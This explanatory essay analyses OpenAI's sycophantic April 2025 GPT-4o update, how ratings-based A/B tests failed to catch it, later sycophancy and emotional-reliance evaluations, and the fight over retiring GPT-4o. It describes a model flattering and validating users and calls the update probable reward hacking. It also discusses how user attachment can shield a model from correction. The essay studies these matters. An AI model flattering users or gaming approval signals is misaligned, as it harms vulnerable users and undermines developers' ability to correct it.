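OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. By that standard, the April update was probably a case of reward hacking as well as sycophancy. It still did well on most of the checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
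| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Trials by expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had not asked its expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance and had published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) with MIT a month earlier, but this research had not yet produced a test that a new version had to pass. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

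The A/B test was also a weak check because it counted thumbs ratings, which the update had been trained to earn. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and get better ratings in the test too, so the test can confirm that training worked without detecting a fault in what it rewarded. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return each day.

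The strongest warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Employees told the reporters that the team thought HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users, and that it set up a channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the update, which had good scores, despite some experts' unease. A week later, it called this "the wrong call".

The public complaints that followed were also user feedback, and they contradicted the ratings. Someone who enjoys a compliment can click thumbs-up without noticing that the chatbot compliments everybody. Once the update reached all users, they could compare examples and joke about them, and the pattern became obvious. This correction worked because the flattery was crude. Slightly subtler flattery might have kept the ratings high without attracting much ridicule.

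### Promises and later measurements

In its longer explanation, OpenAI promised to:

- treat personality, deception, unreliability and false statements as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only an expert's judgement and the A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on trials;
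- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release;
- test more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI had also promised in the shorter explanation to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like ratings given in hindsight, that measure would not protect people who come to like what has harmed them. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details that would let outsiders judge the new reward. It also acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

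GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was the first model for which OpenAI described training directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not say whether these tests used the same scoring method as training. If they did, part of the improvement could come from replies that score well but are still sycophantic in ways the method does not detect.

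OpenAI also kept using signals from users. GPT-5 used a router, a program that selects which model answers each message, and OpenAI continuously trained the router partly on when users switched models and which replies they preferred.

Tests for emotional reliance followed in October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with an update released on 3 October, developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6% in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores are not typical of ordinary conversations, and the gains are probably larger than they would be in everyday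 use.

The next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, tested OpenAI's promise to block bad behaviour. It came out in November, and OpenAI described it as more conversational. By then the company ran the emotional-reliance tests before every launch, and its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that the new model did slightly worse on them than the October version. An early A/B test also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it was still better than the August version, and said that it was investigating. The company could now see a decline that nobody would have known about before April 2025, and had to decide how much of it to accept.

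OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published nearly a year later in September, reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. It also states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. There was no transition period, and existing chats opened in the new model (Willison, 2025). Many people objected, and some mourned. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes one Reddit user who wrote that it "feels like someone died".

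Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. On 12 August, it returned to the standard menu for all paying users, and he pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

In September, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen, as Wu (2026) describes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. This let the company keep offering the popular GPT-4o while limiting its use where it seemed most dangerous, but it drew new complaints.

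On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If the percentage refers to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it amounts to about 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them were trying to build their own copies shortly before the retirement. Developers could still use an older, fixed version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu notes that the company removed the later, continually updated version from the interface on 17 February.

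### Attachment and the freedom to correct a model

A developer that finds a fault in a model normally expects to replace it, but *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment can make later safety updates politically or commercially damaging. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. Training for approval makes people fond of the model, and their objections then protect it, even if it has no wish to survive.

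OpenAI's behaviour gives this argument some support. The company reversed the removal within days and later said feedback from subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant was then more conversational and slightly worse on emotional reliance, though OpenAI has not said that one caused the other.

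GPT-4o's users therefore influenced the design of its successors, but it is harder to know whether GPT-4o had changed those users. It may have led people to prefer warmth, or attracted people who already did.

Users also objected for reasons other than affection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. About two thirds did neither. Many writers objected to losing a choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

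Wu's larger study, which used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, likewise found complaints about inadequate replacements and about how OpenAI made its decisions. Both studies cover only people who cared enough to use the hashtag, so they show what the objectors wanted but not how common their views were among ChatGPT's users.

An objection was therefore not necessarily a symptom of manipulation. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in style, reply length and ability as well as in sycophancy, and users who missed a friendly tone or a familiar way of working may not have been asking for flattery. A developer could reduce the conflict by correcting sycophancy without changing everything else at once. OpenAI has since added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, but nobody has shown that people can choose a warmer chatbot without getting a more agreeable one.

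Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed the correction but did not prevent it. GPT-5 remained the default, free users did not get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI retired the old model six months after first removing it, despite the protests. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." A smaller company that depended on a few devoted subscribers might have found it much harder to resist their demands. The problem is not limited to ChatGPT. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports new research in which some users of AI companions grieved after a personality update.

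How long people had used a model seems to have mattered a great deal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that people had used for four days and whose behavior had drawn the loudest complaints. When it replaced a model in August that had been the default for 451 days, people complained most loudly about losing it. A sycophantic model is easiest to withdraw soon after release, but at that point its ratings may look excellent and few of its harms have had time to appear. OpenAI has since replaced some models faster. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. Faster replacement gives people less time to grow attached to a model, but it also gives researchers less time to study its effects on users.
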